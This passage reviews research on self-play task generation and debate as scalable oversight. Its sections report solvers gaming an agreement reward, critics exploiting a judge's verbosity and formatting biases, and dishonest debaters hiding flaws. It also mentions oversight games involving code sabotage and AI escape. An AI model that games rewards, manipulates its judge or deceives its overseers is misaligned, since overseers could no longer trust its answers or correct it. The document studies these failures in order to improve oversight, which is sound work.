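*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster and Foerster, 2025) applied the same rule to language models. In its experiments with two common algorithms and two datasets, the model solved many questions either in every attempt or in none throughout training. Prioritizing questions with a high p(1 − p), the variance in success across attempts, improved results across algorithms and datasets. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained their second model to predict this variance, so the extra attempts aren't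 needed.

Selecting tasks from a pool is also safer than training a setter. The tasks don't change in response to a reward, so training doesn't push them towards flawed questions that happen to score well, and the answers are usually known. But the trainer can only choose tasks that are already in the pool.

### A filter for valid tasks

A medium solve rate doesn't guarantee that a task is useful. For example, predicting the output of a program that prints a random 0 or 1 would earn the highest R-Zero reward and have the highest learnability. Later work on R-Zero has made similar points. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools, argues that the solver's uncertainty shows how confused it is but not whether a problem calls for a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree.

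In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better reward is the right remedy. They separated two choices that earlier systems had combined: which tasks enter the training pool, and how the trainer rewards the models on them. One 4-billion-parameter model both wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter admitted a program, regardless of difficulty, only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The setter's reward was 1 − p.

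In some runs, the solver's reward depended on the program's true output, and in others it was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The setter's solve rate was measured against either the true output or the output the setter had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output.

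| Filter | Setter's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
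| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| *Untrained model* | | | 14% | 53% |

With the filter on, the solver learned in every run, even when it never saw a correct answer. Every Python run without the filter collapsed. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, these solvers earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. Solvers whose reward used the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so even a correct check gave no information.

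The filter probably also explains why a setter with the crudest reward didn't drift to impossible tasks. A program that runs and gives the same output twice has an answer that the solver could in principle work out, though the task may still be too hard.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried was enough without the filter, but their results for the tiny language qualify this. In that language, solvers whose reward used the true output stayed near the untrained level and did not collapse, because it rules out ambiguous programs. Each task seems to need one definite answer, which a filter or the task format can ensure. The tiny-language test had only 150 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, and all the runs started from the same model.

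Pu and colleagues let a randomly chosen share of the invalid programs through the filter while training both roles without the true outputs. When 5% were let through, accuracy on the target task fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the target task was still 65.1% at 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%. Even then, a broader average over several tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so it would not have revealed the collapse.

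Pu and colleagues compare this with Rad and colleagues' result that learning survives as long as J is above zero. They calculate a J of 0.6 for the filter at a 40% leak and infer that self-play needs a much higher J than training on fixed tasks, since bad tasks change what the setter writes next. The comparison is loose, because the J that Pu and colleagues calculate describes the filter's errors, not the reward's. But the feedback they describe is a good reason to expect self-play to be less tolerant of errors.

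With the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the stored tasks. A run that loosened the filter to 5% after 150 steps had 48% accuracy at step 500, compared with 69% for a run that kept the strict filter.

### Rewarding the setter for the solver's progress

Every reward based on p fails when the solver almost never succeeds, because the score is then nearly always zero. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case, using competition maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The true solve rates were not all zero, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would still fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. The paper's method, SOAR, uses one copy of the model as a teacher, which writes easier problems,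 and another as a student.

For each update, the teacher writes four sets of 64 problems with answers. Four copies of the student train briefly on each set, for 10 steps, and then attempt 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for a set is

student's accuracy on the hard problems after training − accuracy before

averaged over the four copies. The student then returns to its starting point. If the teacher's recent rewards average more than one percentage point, an improved student becomes the new starting point. The teacher never sees the hard problems.

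Sundaram and colleagues tested the results on hard problems held out of training. On the MATH benchmark, they measured the share of these problems that a student solved at least once in 32 tries.

| Training | Share solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts per problem | 12.4% |
| SOAR's problems, then the hard problems | 18.9% |

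On HARP, another set of competition problems, SOAR's problems added 4.2 points over training on the hard problems alone. Their gain was three-quarters of the gain from adding all 6,750 ordinary MATH training problems on MATH, and about half on HARP. So a trainer should use SOAR only when no suitable easier problems exist.

To compare rewards, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with the Absolute Zero formula, estimating p from 32 attempts. These teachers wrote much narrower sets of questions. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, they scored 10.8, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for progress and 34.9 for the untrained model. Questions from one of the three teachers led to little or no progress. This is evidence against the formula used alone, but not against Absolute Zero as a whole, which also uses a Python check and shows the setter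 past tasks.

The untrained model's questions also helped, in some runs as much as SOAR's. The progress reward mainly made good results more reliable. It did not make the teacher better at solving the hard problems, so the ability to write useful exercises seems partly separate from the ability to solve the problems they lead up to.

Claude graded the problems that helped the student improve, and judged 63% to be well posed but only about a third to have fully correct solutions. The Absolute Zero-style teachers wrote correct solutions more often, 55% of the time, but their students learned less. This seems to contradict Pu and colleagues, who found that a few bad tasks can ruin training. The difference may be that errors last longer in a closed loop, where flawed tasks stay in the pool and affect both the solver and later tasks. In SOAR, a flawed set affects a student for a few steps, and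 a test on real problems then determines whether any of its effect is kept.

Measuring progress directly takes a lot of computing. Each teacher update requires 16 short training runs of the student, and there are up to 200 updates. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this took two to two and a half days on 32 GPUs. The method also requires real problems with known answers, which Absolute Zero and R-Zero do not need.

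## Debates about reading passages: separating skill from truth

A trainer can run a Python program to check whether a solver predicted its output. Many questions people would like to ask a strong AI system have no such check, and debate is a proposed way to supervise the answers. A debater's results depend both on how well it argues and on whether its answer is true. To separate these two effects, researchers have held debates about short stories that the judge can't read, using questions whose answers the experimenters know.

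### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two copies of a program. Both copies see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and self-play trains both sides. After training, the program can answer without a debate.

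"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. Each debater looks for the most damaging reply, so a short exchange follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

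Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can only do quick checks, helped by two debaters who play perfectly, can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than the class of questions whose answers the judge could check alone. One such question is how many primes lie below some very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to a half whose count is false. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a 100-digit limit this takes about 330 halvings.

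The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge that received only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best. Both debaters used the same search program, which tried 10,000 continuations per move, so they were equally strong and played close to their best.

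### Why the debaters need similar ability

In a debate with one statement each, Alice's answer x to a question q is right if the judge H accepts it whatever Bob replies:

H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y

A real debate tests only the reply that Bob gives. If Bob can find a refutation whenever one exists, a win for Alice means that there is none, but a weak Bob may have missed one. Irving and colleagues therefore write that debate relies on agents "approximately matched in strength", since a much stronger Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute.

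Using one network for both sides makes them equally able, but one side may still be more likely to win. In the digit game, moving second was worth about three percentage points. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both debaters speak at once, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side extra points, as Go does for the second player. In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, where the two debaters have different roles, the critic swayed the judge too easily.

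The complexity result also assumes perfect play, which no trained system achieves. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly perfectly will be honest too, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. AlphaStar's trainers kept a pool of past players to prevent this kind of forgetting.

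### A toy model

A small model shows what an imbalance does to the verdicts. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let d be a debater's skill minus its opponent's, and suppose that

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + t)))

where t is 0.8 if the debater has the true side and −0.8 if it has the false one. This is Elo's curve with a bonus for truth, worth about 140 Elo points.

If the debaters are equal, d is 0 and the true side wins 69% of the time. If one debater is ahead by 3, or about 520 Elo points, and a coin toss assigns the sides, the verdict is right 98% of the time when the stronger debater has the true side and 10% of the time when the weaker one does. The average is 54%, only slightly better than chance.

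| Skill gap | Verdict right if the stronger side is true | Verdict right if the weaker side is true | Verdict right overall | J | Average outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 86% | 45% | 65% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 94% | 23% | 59% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 98% | 10% | 54% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last two columns give the quantities that matter for training. J is how much more often a debater wins with the true answer than with the false one, the same measure that Rad and colleagues used for judges. With a gap of 3, the stronger debater wins 98% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, so it gains little by defending the true answer. The outcome variance also drops to about a quarter of its value in an even debate. The judge is equally good in every row, and the true answer always gives the same 0.8 advantage, so both declines come entirely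 from the mismatch between the debaters.

The model's weakest assumption is that the truth bonus is fixed. The bonus should grow if debaters get better at exposing lies as they improve, and shrink if they get better at hiding them. Two kinds of match can test whether it changes. When different debaters meet and each argues both sides of every question, the truth bonus roughly cancels out, so the results measure skill. When a debater meets its own copy, skill cancels out, so the judge's accuracy measures the truth bonus.

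### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of match. Their multiple-choice questions came from QuALITY, a dataset about long texts, and concerned science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool marked each quotation that appeared in it. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words in total.

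Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without any training. They generated several versions of each argument, 16 in the main tests, and had another model pick the most convincing. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism. Twenty debaters built from four language models then competed in a tournament, and each got one Elo rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. The ratings were higher for correct answers, and this difference, which corresponds to the truth bonus in the toy model, grew as debaters became more persuasive overall.

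Debates on a separate set of questions, in which each debater argued against a copy of itself, gave consistent results. The higher the debater's rating in the tournament, the more often the judge picked the right answer. With strong debaters, the language model GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. By Elo's formula, 76% accuracy means that arguing for the true answer was worth about 200 rating points.

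The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer in only 54% of consultancies, while people did so in 78%. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so optimising them further for persuasiveness mostly improved their defence of wrong ones.

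These results show that judges can become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, in a setting that favours the honest side. The judge lacked only the story, and may otherwise have been as capable as the debaters. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations, a liar could have made up a different story. The setting matters a good deal. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the first experiments on the same dataset, with short debates and less access to the text, did not make judges more accurate. Debaters' skill also limited accuracy. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly, they found that the most common cause was a weak case by the honest debater, usually a poor choice of quotations.

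### Training a debater against itself

Picking the best of 16 arguments leaves the model unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a model to debate. They began with a version of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that could read a whole story, and first had it imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. Each debate had two turns. Both sides opened without seeing each other's case, then both replied.

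In the self-play stage, the model wrote two speeches at each turn, so each speech led to several possible endings. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side across those endings. Training made the higher-scoring speech in each pair more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference in score. Both speeches defended the same answer, so the truth bonus was the same for both and the comparison reflected only how persuasive they were. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original sided with an untrained consultant 72% of the time.

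To measure skill, Arnesen and colleagues saved the model at several points in training and had every version debate every other, on both sides of each question. Elo ratings fitted to the results gave the version trained only by imitation an expected win rate of 31% against the rest, and the fully trained version 67%. Head to head, the fully trained version beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 270 Elo points.

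On 433 questions, with each version debating its own copy, the judge was right four percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with the imitators, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, raised the share of its cases that the judge accepted from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters probably learned to use more evidence. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's skill also carried over to a judge it had never trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Its win rates with this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant, which suggests that the consultant had learned quirks of the training judge.

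The results are weaker evidence for the 2018 argument, which depends on debaters refuting each other. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether rebuttal mattered by showing the judge two consultancies side by side, one for each answer, in which neither speaker had seen the other's case. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultancy. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, where no reply was possible, as after two-turn debates. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from hearing both sides, and very little from rebuttal.

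Arnesen and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, measured accuracy only in debates between copies, so the experiment also leaves open what happens when debaters are unequal. The toy model suggests that unequal skill could lower accuracy. If truth is worth 1.2, debates between equals end in the right verdict 77% of the time. Debates between the trained version and the imitator, with sides assigned at random, would do so only about 68% of the time, a bigger loss than the gain from training.

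In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), one of the three researchers, points out that making the supervisor more accurate does not by itself make the model more truthful. The debaters had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, so their training did not reward them for choosing the right one. Michael adds that researchers at DeepMind found no benefit from debate on other kinds of question, where the judge was a weaker model and no story was hidden from it.

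### When the judge is much weaker than the debaters

Matching the debaters in strength doesn't help a judge who can't follow them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this second gap, between judge and debaters, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers, and computed separate ratings for four games in which one side oversees the other. In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by reaching the right verdict.

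Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge when they debated. They expected this because the game is adversarial, so a gain in ability helps the honest debater as well as the liar. The result differs somewhat from that of Khan and colleagues, who found that stronger pairs of debaters made judges more accurate. If so, the stronger models' ratings as deceivers should have fallen. But Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, so a change of a few points would be hard to detect.

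Lines fitted to these ratings give estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points more capable in general than its overseer. The estimate for debate is 51.7%, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games, which involve finding a hidden killer, spotting sabotaged code and containing an AI that tries to escape. Debate's higher figure means little, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates are also extrapolations, since the most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart. They do suggest that even perfectly matched debaters would be of little use to a judge that far below them. Tests on code and proof problems more directly address the separate question of how much stronger than the judge a critic needs to be.

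### When neither debater can find the flaw

An honest debater may lose to an equally able dishonest one, even with a good judge, because lying can take less work than refuting. The dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false. Its opponent may know that there is a flaw but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it appeared in early experiments with people as well as in theory.

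*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with arguments whose flaws are hidden. A *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. An *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that the judge can check. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't locate the flaw either, the estimator can give low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show which of them is wrong.

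They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, provided that its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent subclaims, all of them true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, and if each is 99% likely, it is only 37% likely. An estimator can't be expected to tell 99% from 99.9%, so the protocol rejects such an argument even when it is right. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the way the first version defined stability.)

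The proof depends on the prover committing to a near-optimal strategy first and the estimator then responding to it about as well as possible. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator by playing the prover's own model against itself many times, which works only once the prover has stopped changing. In training, both sides change, and the proof doesn't establish whether the estimator can keep up.

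In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair on QuALITY. Both roles started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of up to 100 rounds, the estimator learned from the latest debates to bring its probabilities closer to the truth. They updated the prover only every fifth round, at most 20 times, so that the estimator had time to adapt to each change. Larger language models stood in for the judge and decided whether the final subclaims were true.

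Neither side clearly improved. The error in the estimator's probabilities fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Longer runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. In a sample debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

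Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have a good equilibrium that the usual gradient training methods don't reach. They call the failure structural and say scale doesn't explain it, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover hardly changed, so the estimator in effect faced a fixed opponent. It had an ordinary prediction problem, with right and wrong labels to learn from, and still made little progress. That points to the small model, long stories and unreliable labels rather than the strategic part of the game, which had hardly begun. For the same reason, the results don't support the summary's claim that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator.

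The limitations they list include the size of the models, the shallow debates and the lack of any training signal for breaking a claim down sensibly. They also report no accuracy on held-out questions and no results for the two simpler methods they planned as comparisons. The prover's rewards varied, but mostly for reasons unrelated to its arguments, much as they would if the judge tossed a coin. Arnesen and colleagues used the same reading questions but started with a larger model that had already imitated competent debaters and a judge tuned on human verdicts. The contrast suggests that self-play can improve a debater only if the debater already has some competence and the judge some reliability. This comparison does not test the worry about learning in prover–estimator games.

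### Debate as a learning problem

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper case that a good equilibrium is not enough. Lechner and colleagues note that earlier proofs assume debaters who already know how the judge will respond to any argument. In training, debaters have to learn this from the verdicts. The paper therefore counts how many wrong answers the proposer gives while the debaters are still learning about the judge.

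One of their examples has a single question with two possible answers and two possible arguments. The judge always gives the true answer when the proposer uses the good argument, and gives whichever answer the critic names when the proposer uses the other one. The proposer doesn't know which argument or answer is right, so it picks a combination at random, keeps it while it wins and drops it when it loses.

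The outcome now depends on how the critic chooses its strategy. Suppose it judges each strategy by how many debates it would lose in the worst case. A proposer with the right answer and the good argument always wins, so every strategy has the same worst case, including always agreeing with the proposer. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument never loses, so it never changes. Proposers start this way a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long training lasts.

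If the critic instead minimizes its regret, which counts only the debates it could have won, it has a reason to contradict the proposer every time. The proposer then loses as soon as it tries a wrong combination, and it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. The example makes the worry about weak opponents precise, since a proposer whose errors nobody challenges gets a perfect record and has no reason to improve. The critic in this case is able to challenge those errors but has stopped trying, because the objective no longer rewards good play over bad.

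Using regret doesn't always lead adversarial debaters to the right answers. In a second example, the right answer is 0 to every question except one special question, whose answer the judge reveals the first time it comes up. Debaters who cooperate to learn the answers make at most one mistake. An adversarial proposer has to guess, on each ordinary question, which of two arguments the judge will accept, and can lose half of those debates even with the right answer. The best it can guarantee is to lose no more than half the time, and it can do so while getting the special question wrong in half of all rounds, so in the worst case half of its answers are wrong.

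Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate deserves more study. Their tiny constructed examples prove only that adversarial debate is sometimes the worse way to learn, and a practical training method would probably not keep repeating an answer it had seen the judge reject. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of learning the truth, but a trainer who can't check the answers can't directly reward that goal. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because two debaters with a common reward could agree on the same lie.

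The paper's result about faulty judges is harder to dismiss. Suppose that, with a perfect judge, the best possible learner makes at most d mistakes before it learns the answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make mistakes in proportion to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k false labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. A debater never sees the right answer, so one wrong verdict can mislead it on many later questions. On the problems the proof covers, a judge that is wrong in 1% of debates could leave the debaters wrong far more often.

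## Debates about mathematics: when the critic wins almost every time

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on short stories and assigned them answers to defend. In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, the proposer solves a problem and defends its own answer, and the critic always has an incentive to argue against it. Training can therefore improve the answers themselves. But the two sides have different jobs, so they may be unevenly matched. In early runs, which did not limit the length of critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem.

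### The rules of the game

A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the frozen judge. The judge solves about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so the judge is weaker at the task than the players for most of training. The problems resemble those of the AIME, and Kenton and colleagues held out half of them to measure progress.

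The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution for the others to read. The critic reads the question and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge reads the question, solution and critique, and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is faulty. If six of the judge's eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward r is 0.75 and the critic's reward, 1 − r, is 0.25.

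For each problem, the trainers pick one turn at random, have the model write several versions of it, and continue the debate from each version to a verdict. They update the model only on that turn. When the turn is a critique, all the versions respond to the same solution. The training algorithm is proprietary, but if it compares these versions with each other, as GRPO does, the critic learns nothing from a solution when all the critiques win or all of them lose.

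For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the proposer without a critic, using the answer key to reward it, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

### How the critic took over

Without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer during training and won on almost all prompts. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They think the critic was exploiting the judge's *verbosity bias*, a tendency to favour longer text regardless of content.

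When the critic wins almost every time, the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. If the critic wins 95% of the votes on correct and wrong answers alike, then J, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, is zero. The rewards still vary a little, but the variation has nothing to do with the truth, and it disappears as the critic's share of the votes approaches 100%. The critic stops learning too, because it wins whatever it writes. The two sides have disengaged, like Cartlidge and Bullock's hosts and parasites.

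Many language models have a verbosity bias, though not all. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the five models also strongly preferred text with headings, bold type and lists to plain prose with the same content. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.72 for formatting and Claude +0.68. Two people who judged some of the same pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

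Soumik didn't test Flash Lite, the judge in the debates, but the results suggest that a different judge might resist long critiques and still be swayed by formatted ones. Such biases do more harm in training than in ordinary use, because the critic is rewarded for whatever features of a text win votes and repeats them, whereas a person who writes a long answer isn't usually trying to exploit the reader. Warning the judge may not help much, since its published instructions already tell it to ignore persuasive language and to expect the critic to look for flaws in correct solutions.

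Persuasive writing can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write debates about who committed the crime in a detective story, then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, heavier in jargon, logically flawed or built around an early claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but none of the four techniques was statistically significant by itself. The study probably overstates the effect of ordinary persuasive writing, because it used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and moved none the other way.

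### The advantage of answering second

Verbosity bias explains why long critiques work, but the critic would have an advantage even if the judge ignored length. The critic sees the solution first and can adapt its critique to it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will hold up against any critique. Irving and colleagues defined a right answer as one that the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. That is a good test of truth if the judge is perfect, but with a fallible judge, a correct answer has to survive the reply that the judge handles worst.

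A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a critic can gain by adapting to the judge. Suppose that any unfounded objection to a correct solution has a 10% chance of misleading the judge. A critic that simply picks an objection wins 10% of the time. A critic that privately thinks of 20 independent objections, and can tell which of them will work, wins 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time. No critic can predict the judge that well, but a critic can get better at it by training on thousands of verdicts from a judge that never changes.

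The advantage probably comes from adapting rather than simply from speaking last. When Soumik showed judges two identical answers, the judges favored either position by at most 0.04 on the same scale.

In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's advantage is partly what debate is supposed to produce. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie, as long as the pressure makes the proposer's answers more correct. On this view, a harsh critic does no harm if correct answers still do better than wrong ones, but in the early runs they did not.

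Several rule changes could reduce the critic's advantage. Arnesen and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time, so neither could adapt to the other within a turn. This suits debates between two answers better than debates about one, because a critic needs a solution to criticise, but both sides could still make their closing statements simultaneously. Another option is to borrow rules from American policy debate, where speakers may not introduce new arguments in the final speeches and the side that opens the debate also closes it. A critic could also be penalised when the proposer shows that its objection is unfounded, but the judge would then have to rule on the objection as well.

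### Word limits and slower training

Kenton and colleagues took a simpler approach and limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic's instructions included the limit, and critiques that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning or the proposer's solution. Under all three limits, the game stayed balanced enough to train on, and accuracy followed a similar trajectory. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

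The word limit removes the easiest way to win but still lets the critic find errors. In one sample debate with a 100-word limit, the problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that the relevant cubic equation has only one real solution at that value, so no three positive numbers could produce it. The judge could check this argument. In another sample, the critic objected to a correct solution on a technicality, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

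A short limit stops the critic from explaining a subtle flaw in enough detail for a weaker judge to follow. This matters most on hard problems, where the judge needs the most help. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the limits as a stopgap. They think that debate training with current models will, by default, teach the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, and that better rules or stronger judges might make the restriction unnecessary.

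They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. In self-play, each side's opponent changes whenever the model does, so large updates make it easier for one side to pull ahead before the other can respond. Smaller updates slow training, as does splitting each batch between the two roles, since only about half of it trains the proposer's solutions. Debate took more training steps than the other methods to reach its best accuracy.

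The rules affected the critic's behaviour more than the instructions did. In most runs, the instructions told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. A prompt asking for the strongest possible case against the solution led to the same behaviour. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problem, which occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority. Such a complaint would usually have earned nothing with a single vote, but with eight votes it sometimes earns an eighth or a quarter of the reward. This gives the critic more to learn from, but also reinforces some bad habits.

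### What debate achieved

The table gives the best accuracy on the held-out problems under each kind of training, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training without a critic and training on the true answers, or about 45% of the gap. This share is uncertain. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, debate would recover only 23% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also used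 different word limits or prompts.

The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a trainer without an answer key would probably train past it. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the proposer learned to sound certain, take unjustified shortcuts and write as if someone had already approved its solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, so the advantage of debate for such a trainer would be larger than two points.

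Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to J:

correlation = J × √(c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a)))

Here c is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct and a is the share the judge accepts. When c and a are equal, the correlation equals J. It declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

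The lower learning rate could account for part of this stability, because a proposer that learns more slowly takes longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't rule this out. But slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the debate runs stopped rising after about 40% of training and didn't collapse in the remaining 60%.

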